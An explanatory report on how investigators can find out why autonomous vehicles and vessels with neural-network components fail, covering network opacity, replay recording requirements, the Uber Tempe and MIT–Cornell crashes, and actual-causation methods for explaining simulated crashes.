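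The NTSB's timeline shows that the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, but not why. Classifiers of this kind are usually learned. The rule that discarded her earlier positions after each change was easier to fix because engineers could read it. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

### Exact numbers without a reason

Suppose investigators trace the collision with the fishing boat to the detector, which gave the boat a score of 0.31. The software ignored everything below 0.5. The investigators have the image and every weight in the network, so they run the calculation again and get 0.31. Even if they printed out every multiplication, they would still not have an explanation of the score that would help a designer.

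A tiny network shows why. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

If the pixels are 0.8 and 0.3, then *h*₁ is 0.5, *h*₂ is 0 and the output is 0.5. The output is always the difference between the two pixels, whichever is brighter, so the network measures contrast. But none of its six weights stands for contrast, since each is either 1 or −1 and the rule comes from how they combine. Other weights would give the same rule. For example, doubling both weights going into *h*₁ and halving the weight on *h*₁ in the output would leave every output the same.

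A person can work out what six weights do together, but a detector typically has millions, and one unit may contribute to many different patterns. A network is called opaque because its decisions are hard to explain in a way people can use, even when every number is available.

Conventional code can also be long and confusing, but somebody wrote each rule for a purpose. Airbus could say that it added the A330's 1.2-second hold after a test flight in 1991, and why it chose that length. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so nobody can give a similar account of why a particular weight has its value.

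### Inputs unlike the training data

A network may fail because the scene differs from anything in its training data. Haze is a good example because its effect follows a simple formula, which Liu and colleagues give as

*g* = *f t* + *A*(1 − *t*)

Haze blocks some of the light from an object and adds light of its own. It adds the same amount to a boat as to the water beside it, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks in proportion to the share of light that gets through. If only a fifth gets through, the boat keeps a fifth of its contrast. A network trained in clear weather may have learned to rely on edges that are barely visible in haze.

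Engineers can add artificial haze to their training images, but Liu and colleagues warn that some of the programs that do this distort the outlines of objects. The resulting images may therefore not show haze as it looks at sea. Haze-removal software developed for other scenes, such as those on land, can also misjudge the haze at sea, where much of the picture is water and sky that look alike.

No data set can solve this completely. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observe that a practical data set is finite, whereas the events that can happen in a physical environment usually have no limit. Saying that the input was unlike the training data is therefore not enough to explain an error. Every new image differs from the training images in some way, and the network handles most of them correctly, so the investigator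 has to show which difference mattered. The haze is an obvious possible cause, but the boat may also have been an unusual colour or sitting low in the water.

### Equally accurate networks

Training from different random starting weights produces different networks, which may do equally well on test images held back from training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that such networks can still behave very differently in use. It found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and other fields. "Underspecification" means that the data and the training method do not determine which of many possible networks will result.

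Two networks that behave differently can get nearly the same test score. If three of 10,000 test images show a fishing boat in thick haze, a network that misses all three scores only 0.03 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical one that finds them. The scores would be equal if the second network made three mistakes elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) therefore measures underspecification by how many ways there are to fit the same data and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

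This problem differs from unfamiliar input, although the two often occur together. The haze may explain why the image was difficult, but not why this network failed on it when an equally accurate one would have succeeded. Part of the reason may be the random numbers that training started from, which gives a designer little to work with. Retraining might produce a network that finds this boat but misses a different one that nobody has tested it on.

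### Numerical and timing differences

Rerunning only a single image made it easier for the investigators to get 0.31 again. Even a single image can give slightly different results on different hardware, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can affect the result. In the usual number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. The chips that run neural networks divide long sums among many processing units, and the order can vary.

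Such a difference is harmless unless a score lies almost exactly on a threshold. If it does, the detector may report another boat in two frames out of five instead of three, and the tracker will not confirm it. The AI-controlled boat then keeps its course, so its next camera frame differs from the one in the other run, and the two runs diverge further. Engineers call this a closed loop because each output affects the next input.

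Timing can have the same effect. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, ran simulations of a small wheeled robot controlled by a neural network. They say identical tests may end differently because of rounding, the order in which the computer runs its tasks, the time the network needs for each image, and delays in messages between programs. They also cite a study of driving simulations by Amini and colleagues, in which up to 74% of tests in some set-ups were "flaky", meaning they gave inconsistent results.

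Drones show the same behaviour. Khatiri and colleagues simulated more than 5,000 PX4 flights in places designed to challenge obstacle avoidance, and found that some tests passed on one run and failed on another. In one set of four flights, they moved an obstacle very slightly each time, and one drone flew through smoothly while another crashed. Erratic steering commands often came before danger, but 11% to 36% of unsafe situations had no clear sign of them, so an investigator can't count on finding erratic commands in the flight log.

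Systems other than neural networks can vary in this way. Valle and colleagues also tested an elevator dispatcher that uses a randomised search and can send different elevators for the same passengers. This variation undermines a basic step in diagnosis, removing a suspected cause to see whether the accident still happens. If investigators remove the haze from a simulation and the collision does not happen, they have to run both versions many times before they can attribute the collision to the haze rather than to chance.

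### Missing requirements

Investigators normally compare what a system did with what it was supposed to do. For a learned component, there may be no written description of what it was supposed to do. Kroll and Berzins explain that its specification is only implied by its training data and the error that training is meant to reduce, and they ask what engineers should check the component against.

In the case of the fishing boat, the training set might contain thousands of images labeled "boat", but it would include no requirements for the distance at which the network must detect a boat, how thick the haze may be, or whether a half-sunken hull counts. If the network misses the hull, no stated rule has been broken, and investigators can't tell whether the engineers made a mistake in training or never considered the case.

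Written rules can have gaps too. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement only if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB could identify this gap because it was part of the design. A similar gap in a training set is much harder to find because it consists of images nobody collected.

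This difficulty comes partly from how developers work. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that developers widely gave up writing formal requirements for machine learning because they assumed it was an entirely new kind of software. A company can require its detector to find any boat longer than five metres at 500 metres in a stated visibility. Engineers can test a network against that requirement, but they can't confirm that the network meets it by reading the weights, and their tests will cover only a sample of the boats and weather the network will encounter.

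### The claim that networks cannot be explained

In a January 2017 blog post, *Autonomous Systems and Safety*, the roboticist Alan Winfield called it "impossible" to examine a trained network's internal structure and find out why it made a particular decision. A reader objected that engineers can freeze a network before release and test the frozen version. Winfield agreed that this solved the problem of a system that keeps changing, but said it did not make the network easier to understand. He was right, because the investigators of the fishing-boat collision have a frozen network and still find it hard to understand.

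"Impossible" overstated the difficulty. Six months earlier, MIT Technology Review had described finding the image feature behind an error as "hard (though not impossible)". Researchers have since developed methods for examining the inside of networks, with partial success.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Winfield's, arguing on philosophical grounds that a model built to explain a network can never correspond to it perfectly, so people are left with interpretation. That is true, but an imperfect model can still be useful. A perfect copy of the network would be as hard to understand as the original, so any useful explanation has to leave something out. Explanations of conventional systems are also incomplete, and Airbus's simulations of the Qantas accident were useful even though the flight recorder had kept only some of the sensor readings. The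 practical danger is that a simplified model may agree with the network on thousands of ordinary images but disagree on the one that preceded the collision.

Kroll and colleagues, who draw on Perrow's work on system accidents, reply that conventional technology also baffles its makers. They cite a Space Shuttle mission on which a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, so that the control modules interpreted the same sensors differently. In their view, unexpected behaviour is ordinary in complex systems and does not show that AI is impossible to investigate.

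Learned components are not the only source of unexplained failures, as the Qantas sensor unit shows. The Qantas investigators lacked physical evidence of what had happened inside the unit, but investigators of a neural network may have all the evidence and still be unable to explain why the network made its decision.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) defends "computational reliabilism", the view that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm because it is reliable, without seeing how it works. This view may help a regulator decide whether to let a fleet operate, but it is less useful after an accident, when investigators need to know why a usually reliable component failed.

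In an April 2017 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, the software engineer Martyn Thomas suggested that an acceptable story after the event might be enough, "true or false". Ladkin (2017), in *Validating AI driven systems*, agreed that the exact mechanism was secondary, but wanted a good explanation of why the machine decided as it did and not otherwise.

Ladkin's standard suits accident investigation better, because a false explanation can lead designers to fix the wrong thing. Investigators can also meet it for some networks. If they could show that the detector missed the fishing boat because haze had reduced the boat's contrast, and that it would have found the same boat at twice the contrast, designers could test and act on that explanation without knowing what any single weight does.

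## What must be recorded to replay a decision

Investigators can test whether haze hid the fishing boat only if they can run the detector again on the images it received. In this kind of test, called a replay, engineers feed the recorded inputs through the same version of the software and check that they get the same output. A playback requires less, because it only displays what the system stored at the time. Conventional recorders store enough to play back how an aircraft or ship moved, but almost nothing that a neural network could take as input.

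### Flight and voyage recorders

A flight data recorder stores a fixed list of quantities, such as altitude, airspeed, heading, acceleration, engine thrust, autopilot mode and the positions of the control surfaces. US rules require 88 of them on airliners built since August 2002, and many aircraft record over a thousand. The recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours. A separate recorder stores cockpit sound. The memory's casing must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

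The SOLAS treaty requires a voyage data recorder on passenger ships and on cargo ships of at least 3,000 gross tonnage that sail internationally. The recorder stores position, speed, heading, alarms, conversations on the bridge, and the orders to the rudder and engines along with their responses. It also saves the picture on the radar screen, typically every 15 seconds. That picture is the closest thing in the recording to what a detector would use, but a boat moving at 10 metres per second travels 150 metres between pictures. Most uncrewed boats are far too small for the requirement to apply.

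These recorders suit conventional automation fairly well. After Qantas flight 72, Airbus could fill the gaps in the recording by simulation, because its engineers could read the algorithm. Nobody can work backwards from a rudder order to the camera image that led to it, since a vast number of different images would lead to the same order.

### A collision reconstructed from logs

The best public examples of fuller records come from driverless cars. On 3 November 2007, eleven of them shared a closed course in California in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Four and a half hours in, MIT's car, Talos, overtook Cornell's car, Skynet, at a junction and cut in front of it. They collided at little more than walking pace, and both later finished the race.

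The collision at first baffled the designers, according to New Electronics' *Momentary lapses of reason*. Spectators had seen Skynet stop, reverse and lurch forward for no visible reason. In *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) combined the logs of both cars and traced the accident to conventional software.

Skynet's software drew the lane as straight lines between GPS points. At this sharp turn, the lines cut off part of the real road, and concrete barriers filled much of the remaining lane. The software also used random sampling to match sensor readings to obstacles, so the barriers seemed to shift slightly from one calculation to the next, and sometimes no path remained. Then a wrong match put a nonexistent obstacle in the lane. It disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the software had classified the lane as blocked and started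 a recovery routine.

Skynet reversed and tried again. It dropped its lane limits and still found no path. Just as Talos pulled out to pass, another small change in the data allowed Skynet to find a path, and it started moving. The lasers on Skynet's sides did not measure velocity, so it began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact.

Talos also had faults. A bug made its lane about three metres too wide, so it drove up beside the queue instead of waiting in it. Its tracker reported an object as moving only if the object's speed was above 3 metres per second. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos's planner treated it as a fixed obstacle and steered closely around it.

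The teams could also say why they had designed the software this way. MIT had set the threshold high to prevent false alarms, because fixed objects can appear to move as a car's own viewpoint changes. The team had also stopped trying to recognise vehicles after a failure in June 2007. The earlier software had briefly lost sight of a car at a junction, given it a new identity number when it reappeared and counted it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn.

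Fletcher and colleagues therefore answered all four questions. They were investigating their own work, which normally calls for caution, but two rival teams had to agree on one account, and outsiders can check the Talos half against the logs MIT published.

Talos's logs also let the teams test a separate vehicle detector that the car had not run on the day. It found Skynet, but only in a fraction of the frames and with false detections among the trees. The teams could not have run this test if Talos had saved only its list of obstacles.

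### What a replay needs

A replay needs the raw sensor data, accurate timestamps, the exact version of the software and model, the software's internal state, any random seeds and any commands from a human operator. Talos's logs contain much of this information, and *A high-rate, heterogeneous data set from the DARPA Urban Challenge*, by Huang, Antone and colleagues, describes them in detail.

The log should contain exactly the sensor data the software received. Talos logged data from five cameras, twelve flat-scanning lasers and a spinning lidar that took about a million distance readings a second. It saved the high-resolution camera images as JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space. These are good enough for a person reviewing the scene, but if a network originally received the uncompressed image, replaying the JPEG gives it slightly different numbers, which may move a score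 across a threshold.

Timestamps show which reading the software had when it made a decision. Talos had ten computers, and each regularly compared its clock with a master clock, which kept them within about 100 microseconds of one another. Each event in the log has two times, one for when it happened and one for when the computer saved it. Recording only one would hide any delay between them, and a car at 45 mph travels two metres in a tenth of a second.

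The record must identify the exact software version, because developers change their software often. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB identified the version on the car down to its build number and established that Uber's other cars of that model ran the same one. For a learned component, the record must also identify the weights. Settings must be recorded too, including the position and angle of every sensor. Talos's data come with a file that gives these, and without it nobody could place a laser reading relative to the car.

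*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Transport Accident Investigations* (Ziakkas, Henneberry and Lekea, 2025) proposes a similar list for the AI tools that investigators use themselves: code with version numbers, configuration files, logs of each output and hashes of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The paper reports that investigators trusted a tool less when they could not rerun it with the same data and code. The same standard makes sense for an AI system under investigation.

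Internal state is whatever the software has stored from earlier moments. After Skynet reversed, its planner was still in the recovery routine and was ignoring small obstacles. An investigator who started a replay at that point with the planner in its normal state could get a different decision from the same sensor data. Trackers have the same problem, because their output depends on detections from earlier frames.

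If the software makes random choices, the record should include the random seed. A computer normally produces "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the number that starts it, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Skynet used random numbers to match readings to obstacles, and Talos's planner used them to generate possible paths. The seed may not be enough if several programs draw from the same sequence in an order that depends on timing, so it is safer then to record the random choices themselves.

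Operator commands are easy to overlook on a vehicle that drives itself. Talos's planner ran out of safe paths 550 milliseconds before the impact, and DARPA officials sent a radio command to pause the car 150 milliseconds later. Without a record of that command, an investigator might attribute all the braking to Talos.

With all this, investigators can reproduce a network's wrong answer. To find out why the network gave it, they also need the training data and a record of how engineers used that data. The vehicle only has to store a version number that can be traced to these records, so the developer can hold them, but it must keep the training data for every version still in use. The development process that Cima and colleagues set out for neural networks in aviation includes an independent check that engineers used the data correctly throughout. A company that follows this process should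 already have most of these records.

### How much data a replay needs

A flight data recorder often records 1,024 12-bit words a second, or 1,536 bytes. In its first mission of the race, Talos logged 92 gigabytes in 10,947 seconds, or about 8.4 million bytes a second, even though it stored most camera images at low resolution.

A newer craft might have six cameras, each producing 30 images a second of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, with three bytes for each pixel. That comes to

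6 × 30 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 ≈ 1,120 million bytes a second.

A lidar that measures a million points a second, at 16 bytes each, adds 16 million bytes a second. Video compression might shrink the camera data by a factor of 20, but it would alter the pixels.

| Record | Data per second | Data in 25 hours | Multiple of flight recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | 1.5 kilobytes | 138 megabytes | 1 |
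| Talos, 2007 | 8.4 megabytes | 756 gigabytes | 5,500 |
| Six cameras and a lidar, compressed | 72 megabytes | 6.5 terabytes | 47,000 |
| Six cameras and a lidar, uncompressed | 1.1 gigabytes | 102 terabytes | 740,000 |

Keeping 25 hours of uncompressed data is therefore impractical on a small craft, but most of those hours are irrelevant. The last 30 seconds come to about 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. A recorder can continuously overwrite old data until a trigger, such as the jolt of an impact, stops it.

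The trigger is the weak point of this arrangement. Hitting a small boat may barely jolt a heavy vessel, and a near miss produces no jolt at all. Software that failed to detect the boat can't be relied on to detect the near miss either. A sensible compromise is to keep full data for the last few minutes, and to keep compressed images, detections and software states for much longer. Investigators could then see when a problem began, even if they could replay only the last few minutes.

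### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car recorded a great deal, because its developers wanted the data for their own work. Early press reports relied on anonymous sources, who claimed that the software had registered an object and dismissed it as something like a plastic bag. The recorded data gave a different and much more detailed account. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the earlier NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* list what the software made of the pedestrian as the car approached:

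| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

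The software never classified her as a pedestrian, although a summary by Smart Cities Dive includes "pedestrian" among the labels it tried.

The timings show when the last chance to stop passed. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could reach that rate. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, and at 45 mph it covers that distance in 2.1 seconds. The software therefore had to recognise the danger at least 2.1 seconds before the impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact it still predicted that the pedestrian would move along the next lane, and by 1.5 seconds it was too late to stop.

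If the situation required harder braking than the limits allowed, the software started its one-second delay. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to soften an impact.

These records answer the first two questions by showing what happened and that the classification and the path prediction were both wrong. They also answer the third question for the path prediction, which went wrong because of the rule that discarded her earlier positions. MIT's team had encountered a similar weakness in 2007, when a car with a new identity number lost its place in the queue.

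The third question remains unanswered for the classification, because the timeline does not show what in the lidar data led to each label. To find out, an investigator would need the lidar readings at each change of label, the classifier and its training data. An obvious check would be how many training examples showed a person pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk.

The NTSB could answer the fourth question without this. It treated the misclassification as a known kind of limitation in an experimental system and found that Uber had not managed the risk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

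Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). This counterfactual test came from Uber, which had written the software.

### Who holds the data

The developer usually replays the decision. In the Tempe investigation, an NTSB investigator chaired the group that examined the automation, and the other two members were the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a director from Volvo. Uber supplied the data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators built their timeline from that playback.

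This arrangement makes sense because Uber's engineers knew the format of the data and what each label meant, which an outsider would have taken months to learn. But it also means that the company under investigation prepares much of the evidence. One NTSB report describes the material as a "data summary" of the relevant events, and the other as a "comprehensive dataset" covering the whole trip. Those phrases don't show how much raw data the NTSB received.

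US law gives companies some reason to cooperate by barring NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. That protection covers only the report, so a company may still worry about what its own records would reveal. It may also want to keep its methods from competitors. Even joint research with a regulator can stay partly private. The public received 104 of the 135 pages of EASA and Daedalean's first study of neural networks. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, points out that later studies have such gaps too, because they depend on accident reports that may contain only what was commercially available to the investigators.

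Vehicle builders also may not be able to record the raw data from components made by other companies. Skynet's radars and rear-facing vision system came from outside suppliers, whose proprietary software passed on only a list of tracked objects. If one of these units had missed a car, Cornell could have shown that the car was absent from the list but not why. Talos's positioning unit reported a combined estimate, and Huang and colleagues note that its raw data are not available. On the Uber car, the lidar and radar units did the first stage of processing before Uber's software received any data.

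Even a developer willing to hand over everything may therefore have no data from the earliest stage. The developer can best fix this when it buys the part. The contract can require the supplier to provide raw data, or at least to keep each software version and rerun it for investigators after an accident.

Training data may be the hardest to obtain, because they are expensive to collect and valuable to competitors, and they may show people who never agreed to appear in an accident file. Investigators don't always need a copy. They could ask the developer to search the data while they watch and report how many images show a small boat in haze, provided they can check how the search works.

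### Rules and proposals

A developer testing a vehicle has its own reasons to record everything, but once the vehicle is on sale, those reasons weaken and rules on recording matter more. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away.

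At a March 2026 hearing on the two crashes, the NTSB found that no federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record data during a crash (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). As a result, manufacturers often can't report such crashes properly. The NTSB recommended stronger rules on automation and crash data, but it cannot impose them.

In European aviation, the most detailed provisions are in an EASA concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. Its second issue (March 2024) covers learned components that assist a human or work alongside one. EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and investigators need before certification or after a flight from the shorter ones that a pilot needs in the air. It also asks the manufacturer to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

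EASA planned to write guidance first and then develop formal rules from it. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which do not bind manufacturers while they are only proposed. Any such rule needs clear definitions, but Cima and colleagues found that "explainability" and "interpretability" have different and sometimes conflicting meanings across fields, so a manufacturer could record everything needed for one kind of explanation and still fail to provide the kind an investigator wants. Their study carries a disclaimer that it is not binding advice and should create no expectations about future certification.

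The IMO has been developing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships. It scheduled a non-mandatory version for adoption in May 2026 and planned for a mandatory version to take effect on 1 January 2032. States can choose whether to apply the non-mandatory version to ships under their flags. The code is aimed at cargo ships, so it would not cover most small uncrewed boats. Most of these boats also fall outside the binding requirement for voyage data recorders.

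The broadest proposal comes from Alan Winfield, the roboticist who called it "impossible" to trace a network's decision, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), they argue that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal state. They consider this record essential for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and for deciding who is responsible.

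This is an academic proposal with no legal force. It would close the most basic gap, which is that many small craft have no protected recorder. It would be harder to implement than a flight recorder, because a craft with several cameras produces thousands of times as much data and a designer has to choose what to leave out. Winfield also helped write IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that sets graded levels for what a system should provide to accident investigators. The standard is voluntary, so it applies only where a manufacturer adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract.

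## Methods for finding why the system decided as it did

With a full recording and a working replay of the collision with the fishing boat, investigators can change one condition, such as the haze, run the system again and see whether the vessels still collide. This counterfactual test suits neural networks because investigators can run it without understanding the weights. It shows which conditions mattered, but not what happened inside the network. The methods for finding that out are less reliable.

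### What counts as a cause

The simplest counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the accident would have happened without a given factor. It works when the accident depended on each of its causes, but it can fail when two faults occur together. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more careful definition of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event, and they have revised it since. An investigator has to show that haze caused the collision in question, and statistics showing that haze makes collisions more likely are not enough.

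Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from a model, *M*, which is a set of variables with equations that determine their values. The outside conditions, *u*, are fixed. The notation (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the model under those conditions, and ¬φ means that φ is not true. An arrow, as in [*X* ← *x*′], means that somebody sets *X* to *x*′ by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it. In the 2015 version, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

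1. Both happened: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ.
2. Changing *X* prevents φ, if necessary while some other variables *W* stay at the values *w* that they actually had. For some *x*′, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
3. *X* contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

*X* can stand for several variables, so the third condition is necessary. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. If *W* is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test.

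### Two sensors that miss the same boat

Suppose an uncrewed ship has a camera and a radar, and both miss a fishing boat. Let *K* be 1 if the camera misses it, *R* be 1 if the radar misses it and *C* be 1 if the vessels collide. Whether the but-for test works depends on how the ship combines data from the two sensors.

In design A, the ship turns away if either sensor reports a boat. It collides only if both miss, so *C* = min(*K*, *R*). In design B, the engineers wanted fewer false alarms, so the ship turns away only if both sensors report a boat. A single miss is then enough for a collision, so *C* = max(*K*, *R*).

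| Change made before rerunning | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Collision | Collision |
| Camera detects the boat | No collision | Collision |
| Radar detects the boat | No collision | Collision |
| Both detect the boat | No collision | No collision |

The but-for test works for design A, where correcting either miss prevents the collision, so both misses are causes. In design B, either miss alone was enough to cause the collision. Correcting just one therefore doesn't prevent it, and the test identifies neither miss as a cause. An investigator who tested the sensors one at a time would wrongly clear both.

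Halpern's definition gives a better answer for design B. Only changing *K* and *R* together prevents the collision, so the two misses are jointly the cause and each is "part of a cause". Under the older versions of the definition, each miss is a cause by itself, because the investigator may suppose that the radar had detected the boat, in which case the camera's miss would have been decisive. Improving one sensor in B would not have prevented this collision. Adopting A's rule alone would not have prevented it either, since both sensors missed the boat, but under that rule one better sensor would have been enough.

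The but-for test can also fail when one fault takes effect before another can. Suppose a ship's only sensor is a camera, which loses power, and the ship hits a boat that haze would have hidden anyway. Restoring the power would not prevent the collision, so the test does not count the power failure as a cause. Halpern treats a case with the same structure, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive breaks it. He adds variables for how the event came about. Here, one variable records whether haze hid the boat from a working camera. Its actual value is "no", because the camera was off. If the investigator holds it at "no" and restores the power, the camera detects the boat, so the power failure is a cause and the haze is not. This describes the accident accurately, but fixing only the power supply would leave a ship that still misses boats in haze.

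The cause an investigator identifies depends on which variables they put in the model, and two competent investigators may choose differently. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation as by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

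### Degree of responsibility

An investigator with twenty possible causes needs some way to rank them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the fewest other changes needed to make that cause decisive. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. They illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/6.

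In design A, each sensor's miss was decisive, so its degree is 1. In design B, the camera's miss would have been decisive only if the radar had detected the boat, so *k* is 1 and each miss has degree 1/2. If the ship had needed reports from three sensors and all three had missed, each miss would have degree 1/3.

These numbers are not shares of the accident, since the degrees for the two misses in design A add up to 2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like a probability. It also does not measure moral fault. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately because it depends on what a person knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that one has responsibility 1 and each of the ten has blame 1/10. Safety investigators don't apportion blame, but they can use responsibility to decide what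 to test first.

### Simulated crashes at King's College London

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues at King's College London used degree of responsibility in this way in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026). They studied a simulated car that drives along a track with round obstacles in LiteRacer, an open-source simulator. A simulated lidar scans the track ahead, and a neural network turns each scan into acceleration and steering. A separate program searched for obstacle layouts that made the car crash, and the researchers used 32 of them, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles.

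Researchers looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce a car's crash on an otherwise empty track. They called this set a sufficient explanation. They excluded obstacles that the lidar had not yet reached, because those could not have affected the car. They also required the rerun to end in the same kind of crash, which here meant hitting the same obstacle. Removing one obstacle sometimes sent the car into a different one, and that crash would not explain the original.

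The obvious way to find the smallest set is to try them all. With *n* obstacles there are 2ⁿ sets, so each extra obstacle doubles the work. Elimelech and colleagues also wrote a search that estimates responsibility first:

1. It removes obstacles at random, 100 to 300 times, and reruns the car each time.
2. It notes which removals changed the crash and keeps the smallest such sets. An obstacle in a set of two scores 1/2, an obstacle in a set of three scores 1/3, and so on.
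3. Starting from an empty track, it puts obstacles back in order of score until the original crash happens again.
4. As an optional last step, it tries every subset of those obstacles to find the smallest that works.

The table gives the median number of simulation runs and, in brackets, the median number of obstacles in the explanation. The quick search leaves out the last step.

| Obstacles on track | Trying every set | Full search, 200 random runs | Quick search, 100 random runs |
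|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 237 (2) | 105 (5) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 342 (2.5) | 105 (5.5) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 335 (3) | 109 (9) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 399 (3) | 109 (9.5) |

With 15 obstacles, the full search found explanations as small as those found by trying every set, in about a third as many runs. With 6 or 9 obstacles, it took longer than trying every set, because the random runs took more time than they saved. Even with 15 obstacles, the full search needed 1,261 runs when it used only 100 random runs, which was more than trying every set. The quick search needed about a tenth as many runs there, but it typically named nine or ten of the 15 obstacles, too many to narrow down the cause much.

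*Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), King's College London's own account of the work, said that "now we know why they crash" and that the search needed "orders of magnitude less computational effort", but the experiments measured a threefold reduction for the smallest explanations and a tenfold reduction for the loose ones. The reduction should grow with the number of obstacles, because the computation needed to try every set doubles with each added obstacle, but the experiments stopped at 15.

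### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

The obstacles that are enough to reproduce a crash may differ from those whose removal would prevent it. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect, but removing both does. The researchers call 1 and 3 a necessary explanation, meaning a smallest set whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome.

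In design A of the ship, the two misses together are a sufficient explanation for the collision. Correcting either one prevents it, so each miss is a necessary explanation. In design B, either miss is sufficient, so preventing the collision requires correcting both, and only the pair is a necessary explanation. An engineer who wants more test cases should look for a sufficient explanation, keep its conditions fixed and vary everything else, but should look for a necessary explanation when designing a repair.

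Yaacov and colleagues tested their search on 1,500 crashes, with 15 to 19 obstacles each, on twelve tracks in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator. The car's final obstacle had to stay in place, since removing it would prevent the crash without explaining anything. The guided search used fewer runs than trying sets in order of size, for every track and number of obstacles. The reduction ranged from about 5% on one MetaDrive track to 78% on two LiteRacer tracks. Reductions were generally smaller in MetaDrive, so results from the simpler simulator may overstate the method's benefit.

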